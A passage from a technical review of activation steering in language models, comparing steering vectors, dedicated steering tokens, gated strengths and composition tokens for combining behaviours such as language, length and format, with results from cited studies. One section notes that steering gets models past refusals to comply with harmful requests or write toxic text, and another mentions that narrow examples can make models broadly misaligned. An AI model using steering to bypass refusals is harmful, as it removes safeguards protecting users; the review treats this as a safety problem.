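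None of this shows that dedicated tokens would be safer. Cao and colleagues didn't compare them with vectors added to existing tokens, and they cite work by Afonin and colleagues (2025) in which narrow examples in a prompt also made models broadly misaligned. Those examples are ordinary tokens with their own positions. A steering token trained to imitate a harmful model might have a similar effect.

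### Whether placement itself matters

These comparisons don't directly test whether steering tokens reduce a model's capabilities. Radevski and colleagues measured how often a steering token produces the requested language, length or format, but an answer in Spanish with exactly fifty words can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that performance on school maths remained good with their single token, but they had trained it to replace worked maths examples, so this result doesn't show how the token affects unrelated tasks.

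A steering token is trained to imitate a written prompt, so it might also reproduce some of the prompt's loss of accuracy. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the written prompt reduced tinyGSM8K accuracy by 18 points on Gemma-2-2B and by 3.6 on Qwen2.5-32B. These figures give only a rough, indirect estimate of a token's effect, because the prompts averaged 93 tokens and, unlike an appended token, came before the question.

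None of these experiments puts the same vector on a placeholder and on a real token while holding strength, layer and training equal. Bao and colleagues change the vector along with the positions. Zhu and Zhu keep the direction and layer the same, but they edit only tokens that would be there anyway, and the strength changes with the span. Comparisons between written prompts and vectors change almost everything. The evidence for steering fewer positions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for moving the signal to a dedicated token.

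A fair test could insert the same neutral placeholder, such as a line break, into every prompt. The experimenter would add one vector at either the placeholder or the last word of the question, and add no vector in a control run. Both positions should come before the final prompt token, since an edit at that token directly affects the first word of the answer.

The same steering strength could have different effects at the two positions, because the model may attend more to one than to the other. The experimenter would therefore need to try a range of strengths and compare accuracy at settings that produce the requested behaviour equally often. The test should also include vectors trained separately for each position, with the same data and the same amount of tuning.

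Zhu and Zhu's matching theorem gives some reason to expect a small difference between the two positions, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a model would lose over a whole answer.

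## Combining several steering vectors

Steering vectors that work alone can fail when added together. This matters because a user may want several things from one answer, such as that it be in Spanish, formal and free of stereotypes. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports an example on Llama-3.1-8B. A vector for avoiding stereotypes scored 100% alone, and a vector for answering in Spanish scored 89.9%. Adding both gave a score of zero, which means the model failed completely on at least one of the two requests. The same happened with seven other languages, and only the pairing with English worked, at 92.5%.

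### The geometry of a sum

Some failures could come from the angle between the vectors. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are steering vectors of length one, and a developer adds both at the same position and layer:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂.

The activation's projection on v₁, which is how far it reaches in that direction, then rises by

α₁ + α₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The table shows what happens when both strengths are 4.

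| Cosine of the angle | Rise along each vector | Length of the combined change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.9 |

If the cosine between the two vectors is −0.5, the activation moves 2 along each vector's direction instead of 4, half of what worked when that vector was used alone. If the cosine is 0.5, the activation moves too far in both directions, which can damage the text. Perpendicular vectors don't affect each other's projections, but the activation still moves further in total than it would with one vector.

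The developer could compensate by raising the strengths. For a rise of 4 along both vectors, each strength must be 4/(1 + cos θ), which is 8 when the cosine is −0.5 and 40 when it is −0.9. The developer could also make the vectors perpendicular by subtracting from v₂ its component along v₁. In the example, this restores the rise along v₁ to 4 but reduces the rise along v₂ from 2 to 1.

Direct cancellation seems to be a small part of the problem. Gurgurov and colleagues found low average cosine similarity between the directions for different attributes. They also divided the length of the combined change by the sum of the separate strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio averaged 0.736 for constant vectors. Two perpendicular vectors of equal strength would give 0.71, and two with a cosine of −0.5 would give 0.5. Many pairs failed even though the vectors mostly behaved like unrelated directions.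 Individual pairs may cancel more than average.

### How later layers mix the signals

The layers above an edit are nonlinear, so their response to two vectors together can differ from the sum of their responses to each one. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the first two numbers of an activation, both initially zero, and outputs only the excess over 5. A vector that raises only the first number by 4 leaves the neuron's output at zero, as does one that raises only the second by 4. Adding both vectors gives a sum of 8 and an output of 3. The two vectors are perpendicular, yet together they produce a signal that neither produces alone, and this signal may be unrelated to either of the behaviours the vectors are meant to steer.

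Rescaling also makes steering vectors interact, because adding a second vector leaves a smaller share of the rescaled activation for the first vector and the original content.

These effects can build up with depth, especially when a developer edits every layer, as Gurgurov and colleagues do. For their Llama models, the best constant strength was about 0.5 per layer, and the median activation had a length of about 12. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so adding the same direction at every layer would give a total of 16 by the last layer. The real total is probably smaller because the directions vary between layers, but it is still a large push for one attribute, and steering a second attribute adds another.

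### Strengths that change as the model writes

A developer can reduce all of these effects by steering less. The words a model has already written push it in the same direction as the vector, so the vector should matter most at the start of an answer. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, show that steering can fail if it stops too soon. When they steered only the first token towards Italian, the model wrote "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". When they steered every token at a strength of 4, it wrote Italian words that made no sense together.

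Scalena and colleagues therefore calculate a new strength for each generated token. They compare the model's predictions without steering and with the vector at a strength of 2, looking only at the likeliest next tokens. The strength for token i is

αᵢ = min( KL(P_unsteered ‖ P_steered), 2 ).

Suppose an English word and an Italian word are the only candidates for the next word. At the start of the answer, the unsteered model might give the Italian word a probability of 10% and the steered model 90%, which makes the strength about 1.76. A few Italian words later, the two probabilities might be 90% and 95%, which lowers the strength to about 0.02. Each property gets its own strength in this way.

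They tested the method on Mistral 7B by combining each of four languages with either informal or unsafe answers. In most cases, the method gave the best balance between showing both properties and staying fluent. The steering strengths generally dropped sharply after the first few tokens. A prompt with worked examples of both properties worked less well, because the model picked up the language and mostly ignored the other property. Combining properties can therefore be difficult with ordinary tokens too.

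The method only partly accounts for interactions between vectors. It calculates each property's strength from what that property's vector would do alone, given the words that all the vectors have already helped to produce, so it misses how the vectors will affect one another at the current token. It also requires extra runs of the model for every token. The evidence comes from a single model. Scalena and colleagues add their vectors to the outputs of attention heads, so the results may not carry over to vectors added to the residual stream.

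### Separate layers

Another approach is to add each vector at a different layer. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried merging several vectors into one. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, describe this merging as largely unsuccessful. Van der Weij and colleagues also found that steering general coding ability worked about as well as steering Python ability, so a single vector can serve a broad aim. The difficulty seems to lie in merging vectors for separate behaviours.

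Stolfo and colleagues instead added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. They steered Phi-3 to follow an output format and a length, and separately to write in lowercase and avoid a given word. Accuracy rose for each instruction in both experiments, but they report these accuracies separately, so it's unclear how many answers followed both instructions. The main experiments also didn't test the same pairs of vectors at a single layer, so the combinations may not have worked because the vectors were at separate layers.

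Adding steering vectors at different layers doesn't remove their geometric overlap, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. If a developer adds one vector at layer 10 and another at layer 20, and the layers in between don't use the first, the result is the same as adding both at layer 20. Separating the vectors can help only if the layers in between have already acted on the first one.

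The way Stolfo and colleagues set strengths for format instructions could also favour the later vector. They choose the strength that raises the activation's projection on the vector to the value it usually has when the prompt contains the instruction. In the earlier example, suppose this requires a rise of 4 for each vector. The first vector, added at a strength of 4, lowers the projection on the second by 2. The second then needs a strength of 6 to reach its target, which cuts the rise along the first from 4 to 1. The earlier vector therefore loses most of its effect unless the model has already used it.

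### Changing the directions

Gurgurov and colleagues describe a method by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) that trains the vectors together with their strengths, with objectives that include keeping the vectors perpendicular and the edits sparse. Perpendicular vectors don't directly cancel each other, and sparse edits give the vectors fewer chances to interact, but they can still interact in later layers, as the neuron example shows. When Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, the second attribute often had little visible effect. They attribute this to the difficulty of balancing so many training objectives and don't conclude that the method is ineffective in general.

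Oozeer and colleagues (2025) steer using the gradient of a classifier trained to recognise several attributes in an activation. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most raise the classifier's scores for the requested attributes. The direction therefore depends on the current activation, and the developer can request a new combination of attributes without training another classifier.

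The method did poorly when Gurgurov and colleagues tested it on pairs of a language and a behaviour. It averaged 43.2 out of 100 over nine models, compared with 49.6 for constant vectors. Its scores ranged from 25.2 on Qwen2.5-14B to 69.1 on Aya-Expanse-8B, where constant vectors scored 38.2. Gurgurov and colleagues consider the low average consistent with the original results. However, their appendix describes their classifier as linear, while Oozeer and colleagues' was non-linear, so the test may understate what the method can do. ORBIT, a 2026 method that rotates activations within a space shared by all the attributes, averaged 48.2.

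### Training the gates together

Gurgurov and colleagues get much better results by leaving the directions alone and training only the strengths. At each layer, they compute a difference-of-means vector for every attribute and rescale it to length one. A gate then sets each vector's strength from the current activation:

α = w·h + b.

Training adjusts only w and b. If a combination has n attributes, the edit at each layer is

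h ← h + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ.

Unlike the gate that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used against toxic text, which stays between 0 and 1, this gate can go above 1 or below 0. When it is negative, it subtracts its vector.

Training has two stages. The first trains each gate separately on 60 example answers that show its attribute. The loss falls as the model gives those answers higher probability, and a penalty keeps the strength near the constant value that works best for that model. Without the penalty, the average score for single attributes on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.6 to 81.9.

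In the second stage, the gates for one combination train together, with all their vectors active. A gate trained alone has only processed activations unchanged by other vectors, so its strengths may be wrong once a second vector is present. Joint training lets each gate adjust to the other vectors' effects. The gates start from their first-stage values; starting from random values instead lowered the average on Llama-3.1-8B from 83.2 to 72.1.

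The experiments tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or truthful, making 126 pairs. Each score is the harmonic mean of how well the answer matched the language, how well it matched the behaviour and, for most behaviours, how relevant it was to the question.

| Method | One attribute | A language and a behaviour |
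|---|---|---|
| Constant vectors | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Gates trained independently | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Written prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| First gate fixed, second retrained | – | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 |

The two columns don't weight languages and behaviours equally, so the drop from one to the other is only a rough measure. The drop is about 25 points for constant vectors and 19 for independent gates, compared with 8 for prompts. Retraining just the second gate recovers about three quarters of the gain from joint training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination of Spanish and no stereotypes scored zero with constant vectors, 81.0 with independent gates and 96.8 with joint gates. Joint gates scored at least 80 on every model when the developers combined three attributes.

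Gurgurov and colleagues chose the constant strengths for one attribute at a time and didn't retune them for each pair. The 33-point gap between constant vectors and joint gates therefore reflects two advantages of the gates, which respond to the current activation and are trained on the combination. Testing constant strengths tuned for each pair would help separate these advantages. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which constant vectors with carefully chosen layers and strengths sometimes combined well, but not reliably.

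### The comparison with prompting

The lead of joint gates over written prompts depends partly on which behaviours are in the test. Two of the 14 are complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text, which most of the models refuse to do when prompted. Steering gets past these refusals, which is a safety problem and is little evidence of how well the method combines objectives. Without those two behaviours, the lead falls from 20 points to about 10 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 12 to about 1 on Llama-3.2-3B.

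Prompts also did better on some behaviours. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompts averaged about 38 when an informal tone was combined with a language, while joint gates averaged about 20. On Llama-3.2-3B, prompts averaged 81.1 for step-by-step reasoning in a chosen language, while joint gates averaged 60.9. Vectors have caught up with prompts on many pairs, but developers would still need to test their particular combination.

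### What joint training changes

Gurgurov and colleagues found that joint training on Llama-3.1-8B made the gates act together more strongly, rather than separating them by layer or token. The average product of the two strengths, ignoring their signs, rose from 0.08 with independent gates to 0.46 with joint ones. The share of cases in which the strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%, so in most cases one joint gate adds its vector while the other subtracts.

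This makes an individual strength hard to interpret. If the gate for German subtracts its vector at some layer, the subtraction may offset a side effect of the humour vector rather than move the model away from German.

A reduction in direct cancellation between the vectors can't explain much of the improvement. The ratio of the combined change to the separate strengths rose only from 0.736 with constant vectors to 0.793 with joint gates, while the average score on the same model rose from 45.4 to 83.2. The ratio also rises when one strength is much larger than the other, whatever the angle between the vectors. The scores more likely rose because the gates adjusted to how the later layers respond to both vectors.

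Joint gates also kept the model closer to its normal computation. Gurgurov and colleagues compared the steered model with an unedited model prompted to show the same attributes. For combinations, the divergence between the two models' predictions in the last five layers averaged 9.02 with constant vectors and 5.98 with joint gates.

### Effects on general knowledge

To measure how much steering reduces capability, Gurgurov and colleagues tested two steered Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The two-attribute results in the table cover four language-behaviour pairs.

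| Steering | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| One constant vector | 62.3 |
| Two constant vectors | 41.6 |
| Two gates trained independently | 62.1 |
| Two gates trained together | 63.9 |
| Three constant vectors | 39.2 |
| Three gates trained together | 61.2 |

Two constant vectors cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 74.6% to 32.0%, about what guessing would give. With two joint gates, the model's accuracy was 65.6%. On average, joint gates with two attributes did slightly better than one constant vector.

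Nearly all of this benefit comes from letting the strength vary, since independent gates preserve almost as much knowledge as joint ones. With three attributes, joint gates did much better than independent ones on Llama-3.1-8B (66.5% vs. 48.3%) but slightly worse on Llama-3.2-3B (55.8% vs. 58.1%). Joint training therefore mainly helps produce the requested attributes, and its effect on knowledge is less consistent.

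The knowledge test is also narrower than the maths tests Bao and colleagues used. It checks only which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability immediately after the question. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes partway through a long steered solution.

### Composition without further training

These results show that vectors added to existing tokens can carry two or three attributes and preserve most of a model's general knowledge, which suggests that several objectives don't need several dedicated positions. But the best method trains on each combination, so its results don't show that developers can freely mix vectors built separately. Without further training, the gates averaged 64.8, below the 72.4 of a written prompt.

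The extra training is quick for a few combinations, since a pair of gates took about four and a half minutes to train on one GPU with 60 examples. But ten attributes form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Training gates for all of them at the same rate would take about three days, and each further attribute would roughly double the time. Joint gates therefore have the same problem that Radevski and colleagues raise about fine-tuning, although each combination needs far less training.

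Transfer to other languages is a partial exception. The behaviour vectors came entirely from English text, but they worked alongside vectors for eight other languages. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested the trained vectors and gates, unchanged, on questions in seven languages not used to train the gates, including Chinese, Hindi and Greek. They tested six behaviours concerning reasoning, humour and formality. Joint gates averaged 68, compared with 45 for constant vectors and 79 for prompts.

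The gates evidently don't depend on the question being in a language from their training data. But the models still had to answer in one of the nine original languages, and each pair of gates had already been trained together on that combination of language and behaviour.

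## Combining several steering tokens

A developer who wants an answer in lowercase Spanish can put a steering token for Spanish and one for lowercase after the question. Separately trained tokens interfere with each other, even though each has its own position. Steering vectors also interfere, partly because the developer adds them to the same activations.

One reason is that they compete for attention. If two steering tokens receive shares λ₁ and λ₂ of a head's attention at a later position, the head's output there is

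o′ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·o + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the tokens' values and o is the output without them. Suppose the first token has a raw weight of 1 and the rest of the text has a total weight of 4. On its own, the first token gets 20% of the attention. If a second token with a weight of 3 joins it, the first token's share falls to 12.5%, even though its own key and value are the same as before.

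The second steering token can also attend to the first, so its activations after the first attention layer differ from those it had in training, when no other steering token was present. The causal mask prevents the first token from attending to the second, so swapping their order changes which one is affected.

### Interference between prefixes

Researchers encountered this problem before anyone trained single steering tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, studied prefixes that control different aspects of a restaurant review, such as sentiment and type of food. In prefix-tuning, each prefix supplies trained keys and values at every layer. A developer trains one prefix per aspect and puts the prefixes side by side to control several aspects at once.

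Huang and colleagues define mutual interference by comparing two prefixes trained separately with two trained together on reviews labelled for both aspects. If H is a layer's output for input x, φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the separately trained prefixes, and φ̃₁ and φ̃₂ are the jointly trained ones, then

interference ≈ ‖H(x, φ̂₁, φ̂₂) − H(x, φ̃₁, φ̃₂)‖.

This is only an approximation. It treats joint training as the ideal, and it would count a difference in activations as interference even if both pairs of prefixes produced equally good reviews.

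They also derive a lower bound for one attention head:

interference > c₁‖Δh₁‖ + c₂‖Δh₂‖,

where Δh₁ and Δh₂ are the vectors that the two prefixes contribute to the head's output, and c₁ and c₂ are between 0 and 1. Larger prefixes should therefore interfere more. But the proof assumes that jointly trained prefixes move the head's output further than the two separate prefixes' movements added together. Joint training might instead find a smaller movement that achieves both aims, in which case the bound need not hold. The result is better read as a reason to keep prefixes small than as proof that interference is unavoidable.

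When Huang and colleagues measured interference on real reviews, it grew with the number of layers that received trained vectors. They responded by giving each aspect its own positions in the input and adding a trained vector P there in every layer, after attention. A trained gate then scales each entry of the result:

a ← σ(G) ⊙ (a + P),

where a is the attention output at that position, σ squeezes each entry of G to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Unlike the gates for steering vectors described earlier, these keep the same values whatever the activation.

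The table gives accuracy averaged over sentiment and food type, using BART-large, an older model.

| Method | One aspect (%) | Two aspects (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning, every layer | 81.6 | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| Prompt tuning, input only | 55.5 | 48.2 | 7.3 |
| Gated prompts | 89.4 | 79.9 | 9.5 |

Prefix-tuning lost the most accuracy, much of it on negative reviews, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 34.1%. Prompt tuning's accuracy fell only slightly, but it had started close to chance, which averages about 42% with two sentiments and three food types.

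A second experiment, on German-to-English translation, avoids this problem because prompt tuning worked well there. When Huang and colleagues combined two constraints, prompt tuning's BLEU score fell only from 35.4 to 34.2, while prefix-tuning's fell from 36.7 to 0.4. This is encouraging for steering tokens, which are added only at the input, as in prompt tuning.

Gated prompts could also be used to control more aspects at once. Average accuracy was 67.3% when sentiment, food type and tense were controlled together. Adding required keywords as a fourth aspect lowered accuracy on the first three by at most 2.2 points.

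### Connector prompts

*Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used soft prompts with GPT-2 on the same kinds of reviews. A single prompt produced its attribute about 89% of the time on average. With two prompts side by side, the average fell to 76.2%, and the text became less fluent. The prompt nearer the text also had a stronger effect. For negative reviews of American food, moving the negative prompt closer raised sentiment accuracy from 76.9% to 80.1% and lowered food accuracy from 59.9% to 56.5%.

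Yang and colleagues noted that, unlike in training, the second prompt could attend to the first and its vectors had different position numbers. They corrected both mismatches without further training by blocking attention between the prompts and numbering each prompt's positions from 1. The order of the prompts then made no difference, but average accuracy rose only to 78.8%. Most of the loss remained, perhaps because later positions still divided their attention between the prompts.

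Adding a connector, a third soft prompt of 128 vectors placed between the two attribute prompts and the text, worked better. Yang and colleagues trained only the connector. They had no reviews labelled for both attributes, so they used a classifier to guess the missing label for reviews that had one. The connector raised average accuracy to 87.2%, close to that of single prompts.

They also tested the connector on a pair left out of its training, positive reviews of Mexican food. It scored 89.9%, compared with 91.6% when training included the pair and 87.5% for the untrained fix. This suggests that a connector can learn something about combining prompts in general. But the test covered only one pair, and the training had included each of its two attributes in other pairs.

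### Training a composition token

Radevski and colleagues reduce the connector to one vector, the composition token, and place it between steering tokens. They first train each steering token separately to imitate a written instruction. They then freeze the model and all the steering tokens, and train the composition token on pairs.

For each training question, the teacher reads two written instructions, such as "Answer in Spanish. Use 10 to 50 words." The student reads the steering token for Spanish, the composition token and the steering token for the length. As before, training makes the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If e_c is the composition token's embedding and e_b is the embedding of behaviour b, the full loss is

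loss = (difference from the teacher) + 0.5 × Σ_b cos²(e_c, e_b).

The sum covers every behaviour used in this stage. Each squared cosine is zero when the two embeddings are perpendicular, so this orthogonality penalty discourages the composition token from resembling any one behaviour. The composition token also starts as a vector of zeros so that it doesn't favour any behaviour at the outset. The steering tokens are frozen because they might otherwise adapt to particular partners during this stage, which would reduce the pressure on the composition token to learn anything general.

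Radevski and colleagues used the same 15 behaviours as in their single-behaviour tests. They trained the composition token on pairs drawn from 11 of these behaviours, with the two in each pair coming from different categories, such as a language and a length. An "unseen" combination contains at least one of the four held-out behaviours (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences), so it tests whether the composition token works with steering tokens that were absent from its training. Training used only pairs, so all combinations of three behaviours are also new to the composition token.

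They tested each combination in every possible order (two for a pair, six for a triple) on 1,000 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every request. The earlier tests on reviews were more lenient because they scored each attribute separately and averaged the results.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B in the paper's main comparison of methods.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
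|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens joined by the word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Steering tokens joined by the composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Composition token plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

By a rough estimate, the composition token removes most of the interference between behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, single steering tokens for the 11 seen behaviours succeed 94.7% of the time. If the behaviours failed independently, pairs would succeed about 90% of the time and triples about 85%. Results with the composition token are close to these figures. Without it, they are about 8 points lower for pairs and 25 points lower for triples.

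Some of the improvement comes from just having a word between the steering tokens. On unseen triples, the ordinary word "and" adds 13.9 points, and the trained composition token adds another 12.4. On seen pairs, "and" adds only 1.6 points, so nearly all the gain comes from training.

Accuracy is much lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. Written instructions involve no composition training, but their accuracy on pairs drops even more, from 90.7% to 71.8%. The held-out behaviours are evidently harder to combine. For example, title case conflicts with German spelling, which capitalises every noun. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the composition token generalises badly.

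The composition token outperforms instructions on unseen combinations by 5.1 points for pairs and 5.5 for triples. Radevski and colleagues found that combinations with title case contributed much of the gain, so the lead might be smaller with a different set of held-out behaviours. A judge model rated only the answers that met every request, and their quality averaged 4.9 out of 5 with either method.

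### Which parts of the training matter

Radevski and colleagues trained several versions of the composition token for Qwen3-4B to find out which design choices matter. The table gives the scores with a composition token; without one, steering tokens scored 49.7% on unseen pairs.

| Starting vector | Unseen pairs, no penalty (%) | Unseen pairs, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 66.9 | 69.1 |
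| Embedding of "and" | 55.2 | 70.8 |
| Average of the steering tokens | 58.4 | 64.4 |

All six versions scored between 93.5% and 94.5% on seen pairs, so the starting vector and the penalty mainly affect how well the composition token handles new behaviours. A composition token that starts as "and" and has no penalty evidently learns something too specific to its training behaviours. Starting from "and" with the penalty scores 1.7 points higher than the default of starting from zeros.

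The case for the penalty is weak when the composition token starts at zero. In a separate test, Radevski and colleagues varied the penalty's weight. Accuracy on unseen triples was 59.8% without a penalty, 53.4% at a weight of 0.25, 60.7% at the default of 0.5 and 51.3% at 1. They conclude that the method isn't overly sensitive to this weight. But the scores differ by up to 9 points and follow no clear pattern, possibly because of chance differences between training runs. Repeating each run several times would help to test this.

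Training the composition token on triples as well as pairs brought little benefit. Accuracy on unseen triples was almost unchanged on Qwen3-8B, at 59.7%, and fell from 68.0% to 63.9% on Qwen3-14B. A developer can therefore train the token on pairs alone, which requires far fewer combinations.

### Sensitivity to order

Average accuracy does not show how much results differ between orders. Radevski and colleagues measure this gap by subtracting the accuracy of a combination's worst order from that of its best, then averaging over combinations. In the main comparison on Qwen3-8B, the composition token cut the gap for pairs from 25.3 points to 5.3, below the 7.8 for written instructions. For triples, it cut the gap from 55.8 points to 25.5, still above the 18.1 for instructions. Using the composition token and instructions together reduced the gap for triples to 15.2.

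Some of these figures differ elsewhere in the paper. In the comparison across model families, the gaps for triples on the same model are smaller: 21.2 points for the composition token, 15.1 for instructions and 12.4 for both together. In the comparison of model sizes, the figure for instructions on unseen triples is 52.1% instead of 54.0%. The methods rank in the same order with either set of figures.

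Order matters even more with four behaviours. Radevski and colleagues trained a steering token on Qwen3-14B that puts the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and combined it with three of the earlier behaviours. They kept the composition token they had trained on pairs.

| Method | Three behaviours (%) | Four behaviours (%) | Gap between orders, three | Gap between orders, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
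| Written instructions | 70.6 | 64.4 | 13.7 | 19.5 |
| Composition token | 76.3 | 53.5 | 14.1 | 60.0 |
| Both | 78.0 | 67.5 | 7.0 | 25.5 |

The composition token goes from 5.7 points ahead of instructions to 10.9 points behind. Four behaviours have 24 possible orders and three have only six, so the gap between the best and worst orders would tend to widen even if order mattered no more than before. The extra orders can't explain a gap of 60 points, because instructions had the same number of orders and their gap grew by only 5.8 points. For steering tokens alone, a combination that usually works can usually fail when the order is bad.

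### Results on other models

The advantage over written instructions also depends on the model. The table gives accuracy on unseen triples. The Qwen3-14B figures come from the paper's comparison of model sizes, and the rest from its comparison of model families.

| Model | Instructions (%) | Composition token (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
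| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama-8B | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Steering tokens with the composition token clearly outperform instructions on the Qwen models and SmolLM3, match them on Llama-3B, and do slightly worse on Llama-8B, OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. The order of the tokens seems to account for part of these deficits. If a developer could always choose the best order, steering tokens would reach 54.1% on Llama-8B, compared with 48.2% for instructions, and 36.6% on OLMo-7B, compared with 34.8%. But finding the best order requires testing every order for each combination.

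Combining steering tokens with instructions works best on every model except Qwen3-4B, and the gain over instructions alone reaches 12.7 points on Llama-8B. The two methods have different weaknesses on that model. Steering tokens do well on combinations involving letter case but badly on answers of 70 to 90 words, where instructions do better. These results support using steering tokens to supplement written instructions more than to replace them.

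### Combining prompts without a connector

Separately trained prompts can sometimes work together when placed directly one after another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B and four specialists that other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The specialists covered maths, code, science and following instructions. For each specialist, they trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on its successful answers, so that the fine-tuned model would perform like the specialist. They then put all four soft prompts in front of the user's question.

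The original model averaged 50.4% on four tests, one for each subject. It averaged 65.4% with only the matching soft prompt for each test, and 67.8% with all four soft prompts present every time, or 67.7% when their order was reversed. The combination did better mainly because the maths prompt also helped with science. Some prompts still interfered with others. When Zhang and colleagues added the code prompt to those for science and instruction following, the instruction-following score fell from 66.7% to 64.6%. Removing the maths prompt from the full set raised the code score by 1.9 points.

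Part of this success comes from how they trained the soft prompts. In half of the training examples, they placed text from other questions before the soft prompt, so that it would work whatever preceded it. With the optimiser held constant, this raised the combined average from 64.5% to 66.6%. Training each new soft prompt with the earlier ones already in place gave a final average of 65.2%, compared with 67.8% for training them all separately. Training with varied preceding text was evidently more useful than training with specific other soft prompts. Steering tokens already get some of this variety, because each training example puts a different question before them, but in their first stage of training they never follow another steering token.

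These results don't show that a composition token is unnecessary. A maths question calls for only one of the four skills, so the other three soft prompts only need to not interfere. But when a user wants an answer in Spanish, in lowercase and three sentences long, the answer must have all three properties. Each soft prompt also has 256 times as many vectors as a steering token. The experiment covered only one model, and Zhang and colleagues chose the optimiser and learning rate using one of the four tests.

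They also provide some evidence on whether combining prompts harms the model's other abilities, which Radevski and colleagues don't measure. With all four soft prompts present, the model's average on six unrelated tests rose from 50.3% to 56.6%, and the only score that fell was on a test of truthfulness, from 64.6% to 64.2%. Several trained prompts can therefore be used together without damaging the model's other abilities. But these soft prompts taught skills such as checking one's reasoning, which could help on many tests, so a token that makes the model write in Spanish or lowercase might have a different effect.

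### The comparison with steering vectors

Steering vectors did badly in the tests by Radevski and colleagues. Contrastive activation addition satisfied both requests on 1.6% of seen pairs and 0.5% of unseen pairs. The few answers that met the requests scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which means the text was broken.

The choice of steering strength could explain much of this failure. For each behaviour, Radevski and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 10. They chose a strength of 3 by testing single behaviours on a small validation set. To combine behaviours, they added the vectors and kept the strength of each at 3. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length move an activation 41% further than one, and three move it 73% further. A strength that was tolerable for one vector could therefore have been too high for two or three. They don't report how well each vector worked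 alone, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from combining them.

The steering tokens each had 50,000 training examples, and the composition token had a further stage of training on pairs. The comparison is a good reason to prefer these trained tokens to a plain sum of untrained vectors. It doesn't show that adding vectors to existing tokens is inherently worse for combining behaviours, because the two methods differed in both training and placement.

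Two other methods in the comparison had the same training data as the steering tokens. One, LM-Steer, multiplies the model's final activation by a trained matrix and adds the result. It scored 18.1% on seen pairs. The matrix for each behaviour is a product of two smaller ones, say P₁P₂ for Spanish and Q₁Q₂ for lowercase. Radevski and colleagues combined behaviours by adding the smaller matrices before multiplying them, which gives

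(P₁ + Q₁)(P₂ + Q₂) = P₁P₂ + Q₁Q₂ + P₁Q₂ + Q₁P₂.

The last two terms correspond to neither behaviour, and training never adjusted them. Multiplying first and then adding the products would have avoided these terms, so the method of combining may also partly explain this low score. Radevski and colleagues add that LM-Steer was designed for milder preferences, such as sentiment, and is poorly suited to strict limits on length or format.

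The other method, LoRA, trains small changes to the model's weights for each behaviour and then merges them. This is the closest comparison in the study, because both the weight changes and the steering tokens learned one behaviour at a time from the same examples. On seen pairs, the merged changes scored 81.5%, almost the same as steering tokens side by side without a composition token. The tokens did better on the harder requests, scoring 62.1% against 44.8% on unseen pairs and 33.2% against 17.6% on unseen triples. However, the merging method randomly drops some of the weight changes and averages the rest, which may weaken each behaviour.

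Nobody has yet run the equivalent test with trained vectors. Gurgurov and colleagues found that vectors with jointly trained gates can beat written prompts at combining two attributes, but they tested different behaviours and scored them differently, so their results can't be ranked against these. A developer must train the gates on each new combination, whereas a composition token trained once on pairs can combine behaviours that weren't in its training, with useful accuracy for two or three behaviours on the stronger models.

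## Tokens the model never saw in pretraining

The model never saw a steering token's embedding during pretraining, so one could argue that steering tokens must be brittle. On this argument, the model has no learned response to the embedding because it is unlike anything the model learned to read. Training the embedding could force a response, but only on a narrow set of prompts, and the behaviour would then fail on unfamiliar questions, in longer conversations or under a different chat template.

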